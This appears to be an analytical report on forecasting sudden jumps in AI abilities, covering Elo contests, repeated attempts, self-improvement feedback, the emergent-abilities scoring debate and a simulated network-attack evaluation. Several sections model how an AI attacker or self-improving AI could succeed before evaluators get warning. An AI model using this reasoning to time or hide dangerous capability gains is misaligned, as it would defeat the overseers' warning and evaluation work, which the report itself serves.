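People can often do the part the AI can't do as well. Suppose an AI does a fraction f of a job almost instantly and workers do the rest. Each worker can then complete 1/(1 − f) times as many jobs, which is twice as many when the AI does half the work, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. Output accelerates as f rises, but it is already large well before the AI can do everything. Christiano's expectation of valuable precursors fits this case, but it fits less well where people cannot do the missing part because the work is too fast for them or the AI is acting against them.

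Evaluators can look for a missing component by scoring each component separately and then supplying the weakest one themselves. Sinha and colleagues did something similar when they gave models the knowledge and planning their task required, to test only whether the models could carry out the plan. If an AI succeeds once a person fills one gap, the time until it succeeds alone depends on how soon it can fill that gap itself, even if its other scores are improving slowly.

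### A contest against an opponent

Success in a contest depends on the difference between two strengths. Chess ratings, known as Elo ratings, turn that difference into an expected share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A program rated 200 points below its opponent has an expected score of 24%. A gain of 400 points puts it 200 above and raises its expected score to 76%. If it starts 1,000 points below, the same gain raises its expected score only from 0.3% to 3%.

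The change is steeper over a match than in a single game. Suppose there are no draws, the games are independent, and the first side to win six games takes the match. A program with a 24% chance of winning each game wins about 3% of matches, and one with a 76% chance wins about 97%. The program's match results jump even though its strength has risen steadily.

In chess itself, the transition was slow. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know* describes a decade in which top grandmasters started about 300 points ahead of the programs and were deadlocked with them for roughly the last five years. The programs therefore closed the gap at roughly 60 points a year, and at that rate a change of 400 points takes nearly seven years.

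The amount of hardware needed to gain each point also matters. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs gain 30 to 60 points when their hardware doubles. At that rate, gaining 400 points from hardware alone would take between 100 and 10,000 times as much hardware. AI Impacts also estimates, very roughly, that doubling brain size adds about 300 points in humans. An AI that improved at that rate would need only two and a half times as much hardware for the same gain.

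Individual victories are a less reliable warning than the rating difference. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by 3½ points to 2½. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the best program did not overtake the best human until 2006, by the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings.

The example also assumes that the opponent's rating stays fixed. If an attacker gained 400 points a year while the defender gained 300, the change from 24% to 76% would take four years instead of one. A single rating may not describe a contest such as computer security, in which an attacker can choose the target with the weakest defenses.

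### Repeated attempts

An AI that almost always fails can still succeed if it can try often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% if each attempt has a 0.01% chance of succeeding, 63% if each has a 0.1% chance, and more than 99.9% if each has a 1% chance. A hundredfold improvement in the success rate per attempt can therefore make success almost certain over many attempts, even while that rate still looks negligible.

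The chance of success can also jump without any improvement in the AI, if more attempts become affordable. When running the AI becomes ten times cheaper, a budget that paid for 100 attempts pays for 1,000. At a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10% to 63%.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this. An evaluator who tries such an AI 20 times has a 98% chance of seeing only failures. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row. Evaluators who want warning therefore have to estimate very small success rates and compare them with the number of attempts an attacker could make. Measuring success on easier versions of the task, or progress through its steps, can help them do this with less testing.

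For repeated attempts to work, the AI or someone using it must also be able to recognise success. It is immediately clear whether a program has opened a locked file, but testing a proposed drug may take years of trials. With a reliable check, repeated attempts can work at an accuracy far below the 50% that voting requires, because the check can pick out one correct answer among a thousand, which would lose a vote.

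The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates how much trying again helps, at least on the same task. Suppose that one target in a thousand has a weakness the AI always finds, and that it never gets into the others. A thousand attempts on one randomly chosen target would have a 0.1% chance of any success, compared with 63% for one attempt on each of a thousand targets. Real results lie between these extremes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that grouped repeated runs on the same task into sets. In 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

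The attacker must also be able to fail many times without being stopped. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% risk that the defenders notice and stop the attacker for good. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of eventual success is only about 9%, even with unlimited attempts. Defenders who detect failed attempts therefore reduce the danger and also get a warning that they would not get from counting successes.

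### Feedback

In some processes each event causes further events. An infected computer infects others, or one improvement to an AI helps it find more improvements. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of new events that each event causes. If k stays below 1, a single event leads on average to a total of:

1 + k + k^2 + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 2 events when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When k is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the process grows until something stops it. The table starts from one event and shows the average number of new events in a later round for two values of k that differ by only 0.002.

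| Round | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | about 22,000 |

This is a jump in the system, because the process behaves differently above and below the threshold. The same threshold applied to the first nuclear reactor and would apply to a self-copying assembler.

The table also shows that the two processes are still hard to tell apart after 100 rounds, so crossing the threshold may not look dramatic at first. At k = 1.001 the number of events doubles every 693 rounds, which is almost two years if a round takes a day and less than a second if it takes a thousandth of a second. Arguments about self-improving AI therefore depend on both whether k exceeds 1 and how long each round takes. An AI that has to train a new model and test it for months before it can improve again gives people much more time than one that can improve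 by editing its own tools in minutes.

These figures are averages, and a particular chain can die out by chance even when k is above 1. If the number of new events varies as counts of independent random events usually do, a single event leads to lasting growth only about once in 500 times at k = 1.001, but more than half the time at k = 1.5.

The value of k also usually changes over time. A computer worm whose k starts at 1.5 stops accelerating once it has infected a third of the vulnerable machines, because a third of its attempts now reach machines it already controls. Improvements to an AI may likewise become harder to find once it has made the easy ones, and k may fall below 1 before the AI has changed much.

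Below the threshold, observers can use the average length of the chains as a warning. One divided by this average is 1 − k, which falls steadily towards zero as k approaches 1, so they can extend the line to estimate when it will reach zero. A researcher could, for instance, count how many further improvements each AI-made improvement leads to. The method works only if k passes slowly through the range just below 1. If a new model takes k from 0.5 to 1.5 in one step, observers never see the long chains that would have warned them.

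### Widely spaced releases

Long gaps between releases can make smooth progress look like a jump, as in the earlier example of a developer who went straight to a tenfold larger model. For example, an AI with a two-hour time horizon finishes an eight-hour task 6% of the time if its failure rate is constant, as in Ord's first model. With horizons doubling every seven months, a model released 14 months later has an eight-hour horizon and finishes the same task half the time.

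A developer that released a model every three and a half months would have shown the public success rates of 6%, 14%, 25%, 38% and 50%. If horizons doubled every four months, a 14-month gap would take success from 6% to 78%. The jump appears because observers don't see the intermediate models, but it can still have real effects, since defenders who had no access to those models have to deal with the whole change at once.

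The limits that evaluators set can create a similar gap. The standard test in *Odysseys*, a benchmark of long web tasks, stops an AI after 100 steps. According to *Odysseys* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of the tasks within that limit and 76.5% when it had 200 steps. The score rose gradually in between, to 50.5% at 120 steps, 59.5% at 150 and 67% at 180, but someone who saw only the first and last results might think they came from different models.

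A change in the test can also make a real improvement look larger. The Swedish rating list that AI Impacts used for chess programs jumped in 2008 by four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The list's organisers introduced faster hardware at the same time as they added a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3. Other rating lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a large jump around then, but a smaller one. AI Impacts attributes the Swedish list's jump partly to the new hardware and partly to better software.

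More frequent testing, for example of the versions that developers save during training, can show whether an ability jumped or improved steadily between widely spaced tests. If nearly all the gain still falls between two neighbouring versions, the ability did change abruptly at that scale of measurement. Developers can check this before a release, but outsiders usually cannot unless the developer gives them access or publishes the results.

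## Are sudden abilities in language models real or produced by the scoring?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller models lack, and collected dozens of examples. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. Many of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which a user shows the model a few solved problems and then a new one, without training it further.

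One of the curves plots scores for adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models score close to zero as training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then the score rises sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations to show the same kind of rise. GPT-3 could add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers only at its full size of 175 billion parameters, with about 13 times as many training operations as the 13-billion version.

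Results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, were similar. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

A flat curve could also mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times as much training compute.

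The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

Their basic definition requires only that an ability be absent and then present. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that other researchers use "emergent" differently. Some mean any skill that developers did not explicitly train, and others mean a skill that appears sharply and unpredictably. An ability that starts late and then improves slowly is emergent under the basic definition, but it is not a sudden jump.

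Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit explained the jumps incompletely at best, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer that could be partly right.

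### Giving partial credit

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that researchers' scoring rules had produced many of the reported jumps. It focused on exact string match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right, and multiple choice grade, which gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Either score can stay flat while the probability the model assigns to the right answer rises.

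Their explanation starts with a loss that falls smoothly as models grow. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit. If N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants with α below zero, then:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

With the loss in bits, and with independent errors as in the earlier formula for chained tasks, the chance of getting all n tokens right is:

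2^(−n × loss per token)

The table applies this to a five-token answer, with a loss that halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. The last two columns show two ways of scoring the same answers.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance each token is right | Chance whole answer is right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 25% | 0.1% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1 bit | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
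| 100 | 0.5 bits | 71% | 18% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 bits | 84% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 bits | 92% | 65% | 0.4 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would have about a 90% chance of scoring zero. A graph of fully correct answers would therefore stay near zero and then climb, while the number of wrong tokens would fall from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but found the approximation reproduced the shape of published curves.

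"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether scoring explains the jumps, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, scores jumped as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits. The paper then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to get the right answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

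The researchers also kept the exact-match score and generated more test questions. On the larger test, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts. The small models could already produce fully correct answers, but too rarely for the original test to detect. This result is more useful for warning than the result from changing the score, because it concerns the outcome people originally cared about.

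Most of the other models in the debate were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used the published BIG-Bench results. Possible jumps appeared under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because if BIG-Bench scored most of its tasks with those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The researchers partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the jumps did not appear under the other metrics. They also took tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple choice grade and re-scored it with the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

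Chance could also explain some cases. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations, and a few of their curves may look like jumps by accident.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately, using small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. A cutoff is therefore enough to create a jump, though this experiment cannot show that cutoffs created every jump in language models.

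The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

### Abilities that start late under a continuous score

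In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested whether any threshold would remain under a continuous score. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of their size or the amount of text they were trained on.

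On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese.

Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability a model assigned to the right option. The threshold stayed at the same loss. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but this improvement did not reflect greater knowledge.

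Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100%. It is right a quarter of the time, and its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option a probability of 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. Before the threshold, none of the models beat 0.75. A smooth Brier curve like LaMDA's can therefore partly reflect a model becoming less overconfident, so it doesn't prove that the model was getting closer to the right answers.

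Later papers still disagree about how much the scoring explains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the jumps as contested and says token probabilities follow a smooth, predictable curve. That description fits GPT-3's arithmetic better than it fits MMLU. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is closer to the evidence in saying that carefully chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity in task performance, but not all of it.

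In Du and colleagues' results, scores stay flat until the loss falls below a threshold of 2.2, then climb gradually. A forecaster who extended the flat line would have missed the start of the improvement, but testing models at short intervals would have revealed low scores before high ones. The results are therefore good evidence that an ability can begin unpredictably, but much weaker evidence that it can go from useless to excellent in one step.

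A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size. When the amount of training text is fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters follows a curve with a floor, L∞:

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N₀ and α are constants, with α now above zero. If an ability begins when the loss falls to η, a model needs at least this many parameters:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

If η is below the floor, no model trained on that amount of text will reach it, however large. A developer who knew η could work out in advance how large a model would need to be. But researchers have so far found η by watching models cross it, so Gwern's question about the loss needed for hacking remains unanswered.

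The value 2.2 is also specific to one set of training data and one way of dividing text into tokens. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, research from 2025 found that loss corresponds to ability across model sizes and designs, provided the training data stay the same. A developer that keeps its data fixed can therefore use loss to compare its own models, but loss is of little help to an outsider comparing models from companies that use different data.

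Besides a continuous score, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a claimed jump by varying the prompt, examining easy and hard questions separately, and looking for a change in how the model does the task. An average over easy and hard questions can show a threshold even if performance on each group changes more smoothly.

Experiments on small models offer some evidence of sudden changes inside the model itself. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same point. The researchers take this as a sign that the model really reorganised. These measures avoid the problem of all-or-nothing scoring, but a change in word length or vocabulary is very different from a dangerous ability.

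### Training the same model many times

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size. Each model is partly a product of chance, because training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the data in random order. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of repeating training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine these random choices.

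In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and another that mostly failed. On a separate counting task, performance jumped as model size increased for one seed but rose almost in a straight line for another.

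A jump can coexist with gradual change because the models fall into two groups. As the addition models grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of models that exceeded 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those models.

Suppose the chance that a training run learns a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, and the size at which it appears depends on luck. In most of the other cases, the developer would see a success followed by a failure at a larger size.

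Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups by replacing it with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the right answer. The two groups remained. Partial credit does not remove this kind of jump, because only some models have learned a general method for the task.

The possibility of success did appear abruptly. The smallest models never managed the longer sums, but a group of highly successful models appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads (a type of processing unit) per layer. Most runs at those sizes still did not succeed, so training one model at each size would have given a misleading estimate of the smallest model able to learn the task.

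The same researchers tested language models that people actually use, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset the models' final layers to random values and trained 80 copies on each mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The larger model already scored consistently at or above 25% when MMLU questions made up 10% of the data.

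The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers, but loss on the training text as a whole formed a single smooth cluster. This is direct evidence that a general measure can miss a large difference in a particular ability. The ability was modest, however, since much of the split came from learning to answer with one of the offered letters.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. They ran 80 seeds in each setting. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy on a test that distinguished the two rules. Most six-layer models reached 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

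Repeating small training runs can therefore give better warning of dangerous skills. If 20% of runs at some size learn a dangerous skill, a developer who trains one model has an 80% chance of missing it, while one who trains ten has an 11% chance. But nobody trains ten copies of the largest models, and the language models in these experiments were less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-3. How much the random seed matters for a leading model in 2026 is unknown.

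### Predicting an ability from weaker models

A graded score is useful as a warning if it lets people forecast complete success. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to make such forecasts in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* without changing the definition of success. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to a question until one or two pass the test, or until it reaches a limit of about 100,000 samples. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, where an ordinary test would give zero.

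They trained models with between 0.03 and 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They expected the success rate to follow this formula, in which c and α are positive constants:

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

If the formula holds, the logarithm of −log(success rate) falls linearly with the logarithm of the model's size. A forecaster can fit a line to small models and extend it to larger ones.

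Hu and colleagues predicted that the larger model would succeed 5.987% of the time on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The actual rate was 5.990%. The prediction required a separate curve for each problem. For problems that the small models solved too rarely, the researchers also used the loss on the right answer. A single curve for the whole benchmark predicted 6.55%, which was 9% too high.

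The other forecasts were less exact. For a second series of models, trained on a different mixture of data, the researchers predicted a HumanEval score of 4.40%, and the actual score was 4.28%. For naming films from emoji, a standard example of an emergent ability, they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%.

These are impressive results at success rates that most tests would barely detect, but the larger model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for the forecast. All the actual success rates were below 6%, so the experiment did not test whether the curve would predict the change from rare to reliable success. PassUntil is also less useful for multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide small improvements.

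Some tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues examined eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five, success rose faster and faster relative to the formula, and they call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even after 100,000 samples.

In the researchers' mathematical model, multi-step reasoning does not explain the acceleration. If success at each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits the result. The researchers suggest that a language model may contain several competing ways to solve a task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. A curve based on this idea fits the data better, but they had not confirmed the mechanism inside the models. If the idea is right,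 forecasts from small models could be too low just when an ability starts to improve quickly.

Sampling does not help much when weak models have no measurable success. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) obtained a signal by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. They used versions of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models began to improve at an earlier stage of general training than models that were only prompted, and more fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still.

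They described each benchmark with a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's general loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the slope. E is the loss at which improvement begins. They then modelled how E changes with D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fitting the curve to fine-tuned models. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt forecasts when a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

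Snell and colleagues tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammatical judgement. Their best estimates of the starting loss were within 0.1 nats of the true value. In some cases they could forecast accurately using models trained with only a quarter of the computing power needed for the ability to appear. They also found that MMLU and the common-sense test still had thresholds under a continuous score, as Du's group had found for MMLU.

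If a developer increased training compute fourfold each year, a fourfold lead would give about a year's warning. A developer who moved straight to ten times the compute could pass the starting point before anyone had a reliable forecast. Larger models had already succeeded on the four benchmarks, so the researchers knew the results they were trying to predict. They also applied the method to harder programming problems, as a step towards abilities closer to those of future models.

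If a weaker model can do a harmful task after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, anyone with those examples and the model's parameters may already be able to use it for that task. The fine-tuned result is therefore evidence about present risk as well as a forecast. But suitable examples may be hard to obtain for an ability that no system has yet shown.

Even if simple forecasts can work in a well-designed experiment, they may not work often. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing data on how general loss relates to performance on particular tasks. After a suitable mathematical transformation, the relationship was close to a straight line in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

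Not all of the remaining 61% were sudden jumps, because scores can also get worse or fluctuate, as they do on BIG-Bench. But the result means a forecaster cannot assume that a smooth trend found on one task, or in one laboratory's set-up, will hold elsewhere. Lourie and colleagues call for research into when such predictions succeed.

### When only complete success matters

Re-scoring has shown that some apparently sudden abilities improved gradually. In GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the apparent jump came from requiring every digit to be right and from using too few test questions. The MMLU results and the repeated training runs show that other jumps still appear under continuous scores.

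Gradual improvement can still have sudden consequences. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Snell and colleagues point out that in many practical and policy settings, the outcome of interest is naturally all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that the best metric depends on what people want. If an attacker gains access only when every part of an attack works, partial credit measures the attacker's progress but doesn't make a successful attack less harmful.

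To predict an ability from partial credit, evaluators need to measure something that already varies among today's models and that complete success depends on. They also need to know how that measure relates to complete success. In the table above, someone who had tested only the two smallest models could see the loss halve from 2 bits to 1 with a tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a model a hundred times larger than the second would have a loss of 0.25 bits and a 42% chance of a right answer. If the answer had 20 tokens instead of five, the same loss would give only a 3% chance. The loss forecast would be equally accurate in both cases, but it would support very different conclusions about danger.

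The evaluators would also have to decide beforehand what rate of complete success is dangerous. An attacker who can try a thousand times may need a success rate far below 42%. The estimate should come from models that evaluators have fine-tuned and equipped as well as a capable attacker could, with several training runs where they can afford them. Developers would also have to test often enough to leave time to act, since in the table success rises from 3% to 42% in one hundredfold step in size.

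## Why general measures do not locate a particular ability

A developer with no good test for a dangerous ability can still measure its models' loss, average benchmark score or position on a composite index. These measures are useful for comparing whole models but are poor evidence about a single ability, for several reasons that call for different remedies.

### One skill in a thousand

Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to 1,000 skills, and a new model goes from 0% to 100% on one of them while its other scores stay the same. Its average rises by 100/1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If the average normally climbs five points a year, that is about a week's progress. The rise is also too small to detect reliably. With ten independent questions per skill and an average score of 50%, the standard error of the average is half a percentage point, five times the size of the rise.

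Large changes in an average are ambiguous too. If a test averages scores on a thousand skills, a rise of five points could come from mastering fifty new skills or from improving slightly at all thousand. World economic output averages over even more activities, which is one reason it gives poor warning of a jump in a particular ability.

An average success rate can hide large differences between kinds of work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a separate breakdown by kind of work, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

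Loss is also an average. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a way that loss could fall smoothly while abilities arrive one at a time. They suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. They also assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful skills first. Some skills help with far more predictions than others. The share of predictions that need the kth most useful skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

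Let the loss be b on predictions that need a skill the model lacks, and a smaller number, a, on the rest. After the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is a plus (b − a) times the share of predictions that need a later skill. Adding up that share gives approximately:

loss = a + c × n^(−α)

Here c is a constant. The curve looks smooth because each new skill lowers it so little. The nth skill removes only a fraction α/n of the loss that the model could still eliminate. If α is 0.4, the thousandth skill removes 0.04% of it. But on the one prediction in about 50,000 that requires this skill, the loss drops from b to a all at once.

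If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large has twice as many skills. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models. With that value, doubling the number of skills lowers the removable loss by less than 6%.

To show that the mechanism can work, the researchers built a task with 500 subtasks, some of which came up much more often than others. Each subtask required a small network to determine whether the sum of three particular digits, out of 100 zeros and ones, was odd or even. As the networks or their training data grew, the average loss fell smoothly. But the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a particular scale, generally at smaller scales for more common subtasks.

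Real language models fit this picture less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens across Pythia models ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it improved at several. The researchers suggest that most predictions draw on many skills. They acknowledge that gradual learning, without separate skills, might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be due to chance, they note, because they had only one training run at each size.

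Other evidence is mixed. Michaud and colleagues tried to identify skills by grouping tokens that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Researchers still use the theory. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how model size and the supply of new text jointly limit the loss.

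The theory shows that a smooth loss curve is no evidence against sudden abilities, but it doesn't imply that dangerous abilities are sudden. Breaking into a network probably takes many skills, and if models learn those skills at very different sizes, the theory predicts gradual improvement. The ability would arrive abruptly only if it depended on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same size.

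The best remedy for averaging is to report each kind of task separately, or to build an index for one field, as Epoch AI has done for hacking. But somebody has to choose the field in advance, so an ability that nobody thought to test would still go unnoticed.

### A number with no known meaning

A forecaster who extends a smooth curve also needs to know the point on it at which the ability appears. Researchers find that point by watching models cross it, as they did with the loss of 2.2 at which exam performance began to improve. They therefore cannot find it for an ability that no model has shown.

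In the 2021 thread, Yudkowsky argued that someone who had watched several civilisations on other planets develop AI could use the smooth trends to predict when dangerous abilities would arrive, but we have watched none. He mentioned the roboticist Hans Moravec, who correctly forecast that around 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second, a plausible figure for the human brain. That forecast did not show when human-level AI would arrive.

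Lewis (2026) raises a further problem in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, one degree is the same difference in temperature everywhere. A model with a higher capability score is probably better, but the same gain in points could be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a very large one in another. Even a scale with equal steps would leave Gwern's question open, just as finding an unfamiliar liquid's boiling point requires boiling it, however good the thermometer is.

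The most practical substitute is to test people who already have the ability. If professionals who can break into well-defended networks take the same tests as the models, their scores give a first estimate of the score to watch for in models. METR makes a similar comparison for its time horizons, paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and recording how long they take.

Measuring models against human performance can still mislead, because models' strengths differ from people's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its contractors lack the background knowledge of an experienced employee. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

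Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a press report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. These figures are roughly tenfold apart, but both could be right because the tasks and the ways of judging success differ. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a time horizon measured on one set of tasks holds for another.

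To forecast a skill before any model has it, Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. In their theory, a model learns a skill after seeing enough examples that use it. If a model needed 1,000 examples, and the skill helped with one token in a billion, developers would have to train the model on a trillion tokens. The estimate would be hard to make for an ability as complex as hacking, and it would leave out anything a model learns by practising tasks instead of predicting text.

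### Zero successes

A direct test avoids both averaging and the need for calibration, but it may be too hard to register early progress. Suppose a model fails all m of its attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^m. The highest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one at which m failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

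(1 − p)^m = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 250 failures with no successes, the upper limit is 1.2%. For a large number of failures m, the limit is approximately 3/m. METR runs each task six times, and six failures on one task are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, although METR combines the results of many tasks.

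Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a real example from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested AI agents on Cooling Tower, a simulated computer network that they had to attack through a long sequence of steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

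Ten attempts per model are too few to show whether the ability appeared suddenly, as the results suggest, or had been rising unnoticed. Any one of the other models could have had a true success rate as high as 26%, and by the same standard Mythos Preview's could have been as low as 9%. If Mythos Preview and one particular other model were equally good and had three successes between them, Mythos Preview would have all three about one time in ten. The other models' combined failures are stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the group.

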